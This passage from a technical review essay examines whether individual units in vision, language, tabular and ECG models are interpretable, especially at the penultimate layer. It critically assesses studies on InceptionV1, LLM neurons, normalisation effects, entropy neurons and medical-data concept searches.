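The visualisation tools changed along with the architecture. Leiphone describes a new way of synthesising images that keeps them close to the path real images take as they activate a unit more strongly. It reports that the original InceptionV1 also became much more readable with the new tools. The rise from about 5% to 99% therefore reflects both a better network and better tools. Cammarata says that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the architecture probably matters. Measuring how much would require comparing the two networks with the same tools and the same judge.

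"Easily interpretable" is also a lenient standard in the last layer of a classifier, because a unit that responds to one class can be named just by repeating the training label. ImageNet's classes include several kinds of car and more than a hundred breeds of dog, so if units followed the classes, one would expect a car unit to divide into units for specific cars. As with the crosswalk unit, showing that a unit detects wheels rather than the class would require a comparison within one class, such as between cars with visible wheels and cars with hidden wheels.

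Better training may also bring the layer closer to neural collapse, which would make random directions look coherent too. The 99% figure would be much more informative if compared with the figure for random directions in the same retrained network, judged by someone who did not know which directions were random.

### Rereading the old evidence

Cammarata's team now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to Leiphone, the team looked at what most activates the unit and what most suppresses it. Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The team attributes the whiskers and fur in the old synthesised images to the many cats and dogs in ImageNet, which pull the optimisation towards animal features even when the unit responds only to a shape.

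This answers the argument in *Zoom In* that the two kinds of image have nothing in common. The new label can also be tested with edited images. If it is right, a V-shaped roof should activate the unit, and a cat should activate it less if its ears are folded flat. But even if these predictions hold, the unit is no use for detecting cats, because its single meaning is a shape that cats share with many other things.

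The team also traced the circuit in which dog units seemed to carry the car signal. Leiphone reports that they followed gradients through the circuit, cut connections in it, and concluded that these units respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera. The car signal then passes to circuits for both cars and dogs.

Superposition requires a way to recover the stored feature. In the toy example, the network recovers the cat feature by taking a dot product with the cat direction. Cammarata reports that no later unit in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog units that would recover the car feature. He also says he never saw another circuit like this one and knows of no other published example. This removes the best-known evidence for superposition in this network, though other features could still be in superposition.

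A third experiment tested what happens when a layer has too few units. Leiphone describes how Cammarata cut block 3b, which signals cannot bypass, from 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The ten units stayed readable and covered broader concepts. One unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the toy model might also lead one to expect it. In that model, sharing neurons helps only when features are rarely present, and a layer that scans every part of a photograph finds edges and curves all the time. A late layer would be a harder test, since most photographs contain no sign of a particular breed of dog. The smaller versions of the whole network come closer to that test, and Cammarata reports that they did not mix unrelated things either.

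### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalisation. A unit starts by responding to one feature, then extends to related features, and then to features related to those. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think that the neuron detected two unrelated things. Leiphone gives a visual example in which a unit for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

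If superposition is right, a network could have combined features in many almost equally good ways, so the combination it ended up with is close to arbitrary. Recursive generalisation instead implies that the combination reflects how the unit developed, and a researcher can hope to reconstruct that development.

However, a short chain can link almost any two concepts. If rapeseed and broccoli count as related, so might cats and cars, which both have two bright round things at the front. One control would be to ask the same judge to connect random pairs of concepts from different units. If the judge found a convincing chain for most of those pairs too, the chains would be no evidence for the theory. The order in which responses appear during training is a stronger test, because "diy" should come after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched units grow during training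 and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

### Neurons in language models

Most of the debate since October has been about language models, where the neurons in question are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These blocks take a transformer's running vector as input, apply a nonlinear function and add the result back to the vector. Penultimate-layer units are instead the coordinates of the final running vector, so evidence that MLP neurons are readable does not show whether penultimate-layer units are.

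Earlier results on these neurons were poor. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the work by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he now treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

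He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. Tools can also make a neuron appear to respond to unrelated things. One neuron responded to the Titanic and to passages that seemed to have nothing to do with it, but in many of those passages the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, give firmer measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks at each step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage or in random text. Random text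 is an easy comparison, and if a neuron were active in 1% of passages and the predictions were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, only about 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Two other replies partly agree with Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when it is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is active for the Gospel of John. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if we consider only what activates it. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

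In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running vector but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the running vector needs compression much more than the neurons do. If she is right, a language model's penultimate layer could be tangled even though its neurons are clean.

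inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needs to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or word fragment) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The authors also checked why neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many blocks, look so selective. In two such models, much of the selectivity came from the sorting of tokens before they reached the neurons. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

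These counts help explain why experts disagree about the importance of the same results. Even if every neuron had a short, accurate description, there would still be 286,000 descriptions to combine for one token. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Nanda also thinks that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations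 of neurons matter.

### Tests with people

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people can interpret the units of vision models, which none of these replies did. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses.

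No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and neither a larger model nor a larger training set helped. The newest architectures appeared harder to interpret than older ones. The results for size fit Cammarata's finding that his networks were about equally readable at every scale, but the results for architecture are the opposite of his.

The two results may not contradict each other, because the human tests sampled units across each network, while Cammarata's figure of 99% is for the last layer of one improved design. They also measure different things, since a participant can pass the human test without being able to name a concept. If the examples for 4e:55 show cats and cars, and one of the new images shows a cat, a participant can choose the cat without knowing what cats and cars have in common. Polysemantic units can therefore score well on the test, which makes the poor results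 of newer networks harder to dismiss. However, a participant who sees a few images per unit has much less information than a team with adjustable visualisations and AI agents. Running the same human test on the last layers of the original and the retrained InceptionV1 would settle much of the question.

### Features that no single unit carries

The evidence for using sparse autoencoders on vision models extends beyond the cat-and-car unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the network's early layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. People already found these layers the easiest to read, but the autoencoders found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable helped to represent these features.

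Other researchers have used the method deeper in vision networks. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied it to blocks 4a to 4e and found that related features gathered in particular branches of a block. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) analysed about 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers. These features ranged from simple patterns in early layers to recognisable things in later ones.

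Cammarata's team objects that the features an autoencoder extracts can be several times broader than the original units, so the autoencoder may create some of the tangling it is supposed to remove. Autoencoders also find seemingly interpretable features in untrained networks, so their output needs the same controls as a list of interpretable units. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov studied the last layer of InceptionV1, and no one has yet applied both approaches to the same activations from that layer.

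### The same position with opposite results

If Cammarata's figures are right, almost all the units in one network's penultimate layer can be readable while almost none are in another network of the same size trained on the same images. We could then infer little about whether a layer's units are readable from its position just before the readout. Anyone making a claim about "the penultimate layer" has to specify the network and how its units were judged.

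Batch normalisation, a standard way to help deep networks learn, left Bau and colleagues' AlexNet with many fewer concept detectors, so not every improvement to an architecture makes its units easier to interpret. Cammarata's result concerns a particular combination of changes in one family of image classifiers. A medical network built from similar parts but trained on two outcomes and a few thousand patients has far fewer classes that could give its units recognisable subjects.

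## Language models, where the last layer serves the next word

An ImageNet classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes, and a model that predicts patient survival distinguishes two. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and repeats this for each token it generates. The properties people usually look for, such as the topic of a passage or a patient's diagnosis, affect the last layer's output only if they help predict the next token. Several studies have found such properties easier to read in the middle of the network.

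### From the running vector to the logits

Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream. After the last block, the model normalises the vector at the current position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds the readout weights for every token. The normalised vector is the penultimate layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 blocks, 2,048 units in this layer and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. A ResNet-50 also has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer, but it has only about two million readout weights, while Qwen3-1.7B has more than 300 million.

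Unlike the ResNet, Qwen3-1.7B has enough outputs to make use of every dimension of the layer. These outputs also include the words for many concepts. A direction that picks out passages about snow may only show that the model is about to write "snow", much as a "snowy mountain" unit may just follow the output class of that name. One could check this by comparing passages about snow with other passages where the next word is the same, such as "the". (A language model fine-tuned as a classifier, like the RoBERTa network for toxic comments, has only a few outputs and is closer to an image classifier in this respect.)

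### Why contributions no longer add up

Let r be the running vector after the last block. The usual normalisation, LayerNorm, computes

h = γ ⊙ (r − m) / √(Var(r) + ε) + β

where m and Var(r) are the mean and variance of r's entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β hold one learned value per unit. LLaMA models use a variant called RMSNorm, which leaves out m and β.

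Each logit is still an exact sum over the units of h. But researchers usually want to know what a particular neuron or attention head contributed, and these add their outputs to r. Because the divisor depends on all of r, removing one output rescales all the others.

Suppose r has three units and the model divides r by its length (RMSNorm does the same up to a constant factor). A neuron in the last block adds 5 to the third unit, which has a readout weight of zero for both "Paris" and "London".

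| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| r | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 4, 7) |
| Length of r | 6 | 9 |
| Logit of "Paris", weights (6, 3, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| Logit of "London", weights (1.5, 3, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 95% | 88% |

The neuron's output, multiplied by the readout weights, adds zero to both logits, yet the neuron lowers the model's confidence in "Paris". A direction in r with no readout weight can therefore still change the model's confidence, whereas such a direction has no effect in an image classifier.

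The common shortcut, direct logit attribution, keeps the divisor fixed at its original value. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared it with subtracting each attention head's output from r and recomputing the divisor in GPT-2 Small. The shortcut's average error was 49% of the average true effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing each LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant, and the error fell to zero, as it must when the divisor is constant. Even in the original model, apart from the effect of β, the logits the shortcut predicts after a removal differ from the true ones only by a common factor, so it ranks the tokens correctly and gets only the confidence wrong.

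### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons in real models work like the one in the example. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked in GPT-2 Small's last block for neurons with large output weights w that affect all tokens about equally. For each neuron, they took the cosine between w and every token's row of the unembedding matrix, (Wₜ·w) / (‖Wₜ‖‖w‖), and computed its variance over tokens. A low variance means that the neuron hardly favours any token over another. They called the neurons with large weights and low variance entropy neurons, after earlier work. (Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.)

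These neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions, to which the unembedding matrix gives almost no weight. To test whether they work through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons but hardly changed it for 100 random neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing three entropy neurons' activations with their means changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in Baroni and colleagues' version with constant divisors. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons' effect but did not eliminate it.

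One entropy neuron makes GPT-2 Small less confident in its predictions when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice, which normally makes it very confident the second time. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. A researcher who looked only at what activates this neuron might label it a detector of repeated text and miss its effect on the output. Other neurons in the last block raise or lower every token's logit according to how common the token is. A neuron can therefore have one clear function without representing a concept in the text, which also limits what can be concluded about concepts from Cammarata's high figures for readable neurons.

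In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect whether a model answers from what it has learned or from what it has just read. They gave the model a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then had it complete the same sentence. In the model Phi-1.5, they set 12 entropy neurons to their average activations. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The neurons seem to reduce copying slightly, but they rarely determine whether the model answers from memory or context.

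### Easier to read in the middle

Skean, Arefin and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of layers in *Layer by Layer* (2025). They used each layer's vectors as summaries of texts in 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks from a standard benchmark. The models included Pythia and Llama 3 (transformers that predict the next token), BERT (a transformer that fills in missing words) and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

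Choosing the best of dozens of layers favours the intermediate ones, so a gain of 2% might be partly luck, but a gain of 16% is too large to explain that way. The last layer may still hold the information despite its lower score, because clustering and ranking depend on distances between vectors, and differences that matter only for the next token can outweigh differences in topic that a trained probe would still find. Abrahao's measurements fit this, since most of the variation in the late layers of language models was between contexts with the same next word.

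Other studies have found similar results. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that middle layers hold compact representations of abstract rules that don't depend on the words used to express them. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work on multilingual models in which correlations between languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then fell.

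Image models mostly behave differently. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to the last layer in four image transformers, including one trained on labels. The exception was AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image and did best in its middle layers. They attribute the difference to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each piece of its input from the pieces before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT isn't autoregressive and its middle layers also beat its last. Still, the last layer seems a much better place to look for concepts in an image classifier trained on labels than in a language model.

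### Turning concepts into words

The usual explanation is that late layers convert the results of earlier layers into a prediction. The architecture makes this plausible, because later positions can use attention to read a token's vectors from earlier layers, but only the unembedding matrix uses the final one. The final vector therefore doesn't need to keep information that will matter ten words later.

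Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that a model works in four overlapping stages, in which it combines word fragments into words and names, builds up features of the text, turns these into candidate tokens, and sharpens the choice among them. They applied the unembedding matrix to the running vector after every block and found little progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the blocks. They also counted prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the depth, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers.

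Depth alone doesn't determine where this conversion happens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same block several times. In most of them, prediction and suppression neurons were concentrated in the closing section, which runs only once. In one, Ouro, they also appeared in the repeated block, so the layers at the start of the next loop had to convert the vector back.

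Applying the unembedding matrix to an early layer's vector could miss a prediction that the model stores in a different form at that layer. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, avoid this by comparing vectors only within a layer. They ran each vocabulary token through the model by itself and recorded the sign of each unit, then found the tokens whose signs best matched those of the vector at the end of a prompt. For "the capital of France is", the closest tokens included "capital" and "city" at 12% of the depth and London, Madrid and Paris at 38%. Paris became dominant only near 75%. Across eight models, this method was best at choosing answers from a supplied list at 74% to 89% of the depth, where its accuracy was 68% to 80%.

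However, the same study detected 98% to 100% of 175 categories, such as animals and professions, at every depth of four models. The results differ because these categories are fixed properties of a single word, and the embedding matrix, which supplies the vectors before the first block, already distinguished them almost perfectly. Nalagatla and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the units that best detect a category in the input and those that most influence whether the model writes a word from that category.

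The last layer may be especially rich in concepts that describe the next word. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B that were related to the next noun. Their number rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24, then levelled off. The number of features that responded to several nouns from one category rose slightly, stayed nearly constant, then jumped in the last layer. Each layer had its own autoencoder, so differences between the autoencoders may explain part of the jump.

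### Diagnoses in hospital notes

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of diagnoses in every layer of 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and grouped them by main diagnosis into 17 chapters of ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. (The paper's chapter counts add up to 9,217, not 8,617.) At each layer, they averaged the running vector over all the tokens in a summary and passed the average through a sparse autoencoder. They used half of the summaries to choose features and the other half to test them.

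A single feature could separate a chapter from the rest fairly well. At the best depth, the AUC (the chance that a note from the chapter scores higher than one from another chapter) was 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen-family models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma-family models. Linear probes using the whole vector reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the models. Separation was almost as good in the first layers as in later ones. For five of the Gemma models, the autoencoders stopped giving valid values before the last layer, so the evidence about that layer comes mainly from the Qwen models.

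This flat profile is weak evidence about the vector that produces the model's answer, because the readout uses only the last position, not an average over the note. The notes also included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the words alone may explain why the first layers did so well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the features respond to the clinical situation, because a bare diagnosis activated only two or three of a chapter's ten best features, while a full note activated all ten. But a full note is much longer, which gives each feature many more chances to activate. Removing diagnosis names from full notes would be a better test.

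They also tested whether the models could use these concepts. For each chapter, they took the difference between class means in the autoencoder's features and converted it back into a direction in the running vector. They asked the models to choose a note's chapter from a lettered list, added the correct chapter's direction at the last position, and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They chose the layer and strength using half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half.

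| | Qwen family | Gemma family |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for the intervention | 19 to 54 (about 60% to 85% of depth) | 2 to 11 |
| Probability of the correct letter before | 0.11 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.55 |
| Increase | 0.041 to 0.078 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| Increase beyond that from random directions | 0.033 to 0.094 | −0.003 to 0.041 |

The effect is convincing for Qwen. Adding the correct letter's readout weights did not reproduce it, so the direction did more than directly raise that letter's score. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the intervention's effect on the answer differed more than tenfold between some layers that separated the chapters almost equally well, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

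The evidence for Gemma is much weaker. For two of the 27-billion-parameter models, the confidence interval for the increase includes zero. In the two Gemma models without instruction training, most of the advantage over random directions came from random directions making results worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the intervention works best in the layers where a model selects how to express what it has computed, but Gemma's best layers were all in the first third of the network.

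The printed prompt also pairs most chapters from G onwards with the wrong ICD-9 codes. For example, it lists 390–459, the codes for circulatory diseases, under sense organs. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, some models may have split their probability between the letter with the right name and the letter with the right codes, and adding the direction may have helped partly by resolving that conflict. The researchers also had to know the correct chapter to choose the direction, so the increase shows that a model can use the direction when someone adds it, but not how much the model relied on it before. Subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the correct letter, which is better evidence that the models normally use it.

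In a more realistic test, three models wrote their own diagnoses while the researchers added the correct direction at every token. This gave 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, though the gain in the one Gemma model tested was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A surgeon in training and a medical student also compared answers to 38 orthopaedic cases. They preferred the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal concept in 55.7% of the judgments that weren't ties, which is compatible with chance. This share rose to 76% in the quarter of pairs where the concept's strength differed most. But the p-values treat the judgments as independent even though both raters judged the same pairs, which makes this result look more certain than it is.

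In II-Medical-8B, one of the Qwen-family models, the vectors just before the answer separated the correct chapter from the others more clearly than in any other model in the study. Yet the model gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and was right only 6.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the correct chapter's direction raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, so the model would still usually have been wrong.

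## Patient records and electrocardiograms searched layer by layer

Much of a patient's record is not text. It consists of tables of vital signs, past admissions and known conditions, or of traces from a machine, and researchers have searched networks for both kinds of data for units that stand for diagnoses. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, January 2026) describes a search in TabPFN, a general-purpose transformer for tables. TabPFN receives labelled rows and a new row together and predicts the new row's label without any change to its weights. (A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one concept and nothing else.)

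The data came from a Boston emergency department and described each visit with 64 features known at triage. TabPFN predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and admission to hospital. It performed as well as the best earlier models, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.88. The concepts were the diagnosis codes from each visit, at three levels of detail: 24 broad groups, 1,239 categories and 5,684 specific codes. TabPFN has 12 layers of 192 units, so there were 2,304 units to search.

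### Surprisal and selectivity

Knauer and Rodner first computed the mutual information Iᵢⱼ between unit i and concept j, which is 0 if the unit's activation says nothing about the diagnosis. They then ranked the units for each concept:

pᵢⱼ = share of all units whose information about concept j is at least Iᵢⱼ

surprisalᵢⱼ = −ln pᵢⱼ

selectivityᵢⱼ = surprisalᵢⱼ / (sum of unit i's surprisals over all concepts)

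The top-ranked unit for a concept has p = 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74, while a unit in the middle of the ranking has a surprisal of 0.69. A unit's selectivity is 1 if it ranks last for every other concept. For each outcome, Knauer and Rodner reported the unit-concept pair that did best on surprisal and selectivity combined.

| Outcome | Layer | Diagnosis group | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
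|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission | 8 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death | 9 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 1 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs were statistically significant. No unit had a selectivity above 0.73, so Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells, only moderately selective units.

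Even that may be too generous, because a rank doesn't measure strength. Some unit must come first for every concept, including concepts that the network does not represent at all, so a surprisal of 7.74 is no evidence by itself. A unit can also be highly selective largely because it is uninformative about everything else, as the intensive-care unit is. Its surprisal of 6.13 means that it ranked fifth for congenital malformations. For its selectivity to be 0.73, its surprisals for all the other groups must add up to only about 2.3, so typically about nine in ten units carried at least as much information about each of those groups.

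The p-values are calculated as if a unit's ranks for different concepts were independent, which is unlikely. Suppose 230 of the 2,304 units rank near the bottom for every common diagnosis. If a rare diagnosis has too few patients for reliable ranks, its top five units are close to a random draw, and the chance that at least one of them is among those 230 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That unit would look highly selective for the rare diagnosis. Congenital malformations and transport accidents are probably rare reasons for an emergency visit, so this may be why they ranked highest. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their test doesn't account for scarce data or dependence between concepts.

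They also identified the inputs that were most informative about each unit's activation when the diagnosis was present. For the admission unit, these were recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the triage urgency score. They suggest that these inputs may be signs of a chest injury from an accident, but the same inputs would also fit a patient with worsening lung disease.

### The second search

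Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner repeated the search in *ConceptTracer* (April 2026) with a newer TabPFN and different statistics. They replaced surprisal with saliency, which is the mutual information itself on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined selectivity as a concept's share of a unit's total saliency. To test significance, they shuffled whole sets of diagnoses among patients many times and counted how often the shuffled data gave scores as high as the real data. Keeping each patient's diagnoses together preserved the correlations between them, which the first test ignored.

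| | First search | ConceptTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 12 layers of 192 | 24 layers of 192 |
| Score for a pair | Rank among units | Mutual information |
| Significance test | Formula assuming independence | Shuffled diagnoses |
| Specific codes, categories, groups | 5,684, 1,239, 24 | 354, 282, 24 |
| Labelled visits for predicting death | 512 | 352 |
| Leading concepts | Transport accidents, congenital malformations | Mental disorders, depression, heart failure, cancer, obesity and others |

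Fewer than 1% of the 4,608 units (at most 46) were significant. The leading pairs again came from early, middle and late layers.

The leading concepts had changed completely. The switch from ranks to information is a likelier reason than Knauer and colleagues' removal of diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, since all 24 broad groups survived that filter, including the two that led the first search. With the new statistics, a unit can no longer score highly just by ranking first for a concept that no unit encodes. But the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the second study also used a different model and removed training patients who appeared in the test set. Running the new statistics on the old TabPFN would help separate these explanations.

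Some of the new associations may only reflect the inputs. One of the leading units for predicting death was in layer 0 and responded to a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders. TabPFN's inputs already include a feature for these disorders, so a unit that copied it would be informative about that diagnosis. The unit was less informative about dehydration, which the same feature covers, and Knauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the network distinguishes the two. But a copy of the feature could show the same gap if the feature tracked one diagnosis more closely than the other. The paper has no baseline for how informative each input is about each diagnosis on its own.

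Neither study switched a unit off. The second only proposes, as future work, finding units related to bias and reducing their influence. So we know that a few units in TabPFN correlate with diagnoses, but not whether any of them affects a predicted risk. One could test the unit in layer 12 by replacing its activation with its average and counting how many predictions of intensive care change. Neither paper describes what lies between the last of these layers and the output, so that layer is the penultimate one only if a single linear map follows it.

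### An electrocardiogram model where depth matters

Duan, Naik and colleagues (July 2026), in *CADENCE*, found a much clearer pattern across layers in a network for electrocardiograms (ECGs). Its developers had trained it on data from about 1.7 million people to reconstruct hidden parts of their recordings. The network is a transformer with six layers of 768 units that splits a standard 12-lead recording into 1,200 pieces, each a tenth of a second from one lead.

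Duan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer, with a dictionary of 8,192 directions that they call atoms. For every diagnosis, they looked for the single direction and the single unit that best separated recordings with and without it. They also trained linear probes on whole layers. The table averages the AUCs they list for 16 diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and signs of old heart attacks.

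| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Best autoencoder direction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe on all units | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The diagnoses were most separable in the deepest layer, though they were almost as separable in layer 5. Single units improved only slightly with depth and peaked at layer 4, so a researcher who searched only for single units would have missed most of the trend.

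The autoencoder had an advantage in this comparison because it offered 8,192 candidate directions, against 768 units. Chance explains little of its lead, since random values stayed at an AUC of 0.5. A bigger concern is that the diagnoses came from keyword searches of automated ECG reports, so the directions may partly reflect the reporting software's rules. But Duan and colleagues also applied the unchanged autoencoders to cardiologist-labelled recordings from another country. There the best direction had a mean AUC of 0.825, and the best unit 0.720.

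### A prediction split into named parts

Duan and colleagues then used the autoencoder's directions to predict each diagnosis with logistic regression. The log-odds are a constant plus a sum of terms βᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the highest activation of direction i anywhere in the recording and βᵢ is its weight. Each term is a direction's contribution to the log-odds, as at a penultimate layer, and the direction's name tells the reader what the term represents.

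For premature ventricular contractions, a type of extra heartbeat, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.947. Among the directions Duan and colleagues could illustrate, the one with the largest weight had a β of 0.73, about three times the next. The automated reports mentioned frequent premature ventricular contractions about 90 times as often for recordings that activated this direction as for recordings in general. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that names based on these reports are not independent evidence, because the same reports supplied the labels. They also had a language model describe directions from the shape of the waveform alone, then predict from each description where the direction would be active. For 1,000 directions, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.65. Only 2,991 of the 8,192 directions met the conditions for a description, which would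 leave many contributions without one.

This readout explains the new classifier's predictions, not the ECG network's own outputs. The same is true of the removal experiment, which used linear predictors that the researchers trained on the average of the layer-6 vectors. For each target, they found the direction that contributed most to confident positive predictions on 80 recordings and set its activation to zero. The log-odds fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block (a delay in the heart's electrical conduction) and by 0.27 for death within a year. Removing a random direction, or one for atrial fibrillation, had no effect.

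The experiment's setup partly guarantees this selectivity, because removing a direction just before a linear readout only subtracts that direction's contribution. Duan and colleagues chose the target direction because it contributed most, and the atrial fibrillation direction because it was at right angles to the predictor's weights and so contributed nothing. The new information is the size of the effect, which is modest. A drop of 0.62 would lower a predicted probability of 90% to about 83%, so a confident prediction of the block doesn't depend on that one direction alone.

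### Why depth mattered in one model and not the other

The inputs probably explain part of the difference. An ECG network has to detect early beats and long intervals from raw voltages, and some of these patterns extend over several beats. TabPFN's inputs already include a patient's known conditions, so its first layers can be informative about diagnoses without much computation. Similarly, in the language models given hospital notes, single features separated diagnoses almost as well in the first layers as in later ones.

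The methods also differed. Knauer and colleagues looked for the few best pairs in the whole network, while Duan and colleagues scored the same diagnoses at every layer. Finding the four best pairs in layers 1, 8, 9 and 12 doesn't rule out a gradual improvement with depth. The TabPFN studies also examined only single units, and single units showed little trend with depth in the ECG model either. Because TabPFN is a transformer, there is less reason to expect its individual units to represent concepts. Training linear probes for the same diagnoses at each of TabPFN's layers would be a fairer comparison.

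The deepest ECG layer, layer 6, was also followed by further layers during training. These turned its vectors back into waveforms, and Duan and colleagues discarded them. Layer 6 therefore doesn't show what happens just before the original network's output, and it becomes a penultimate layer only when someone puts a linear predictor on top of it.

### Putting the concepts there by design

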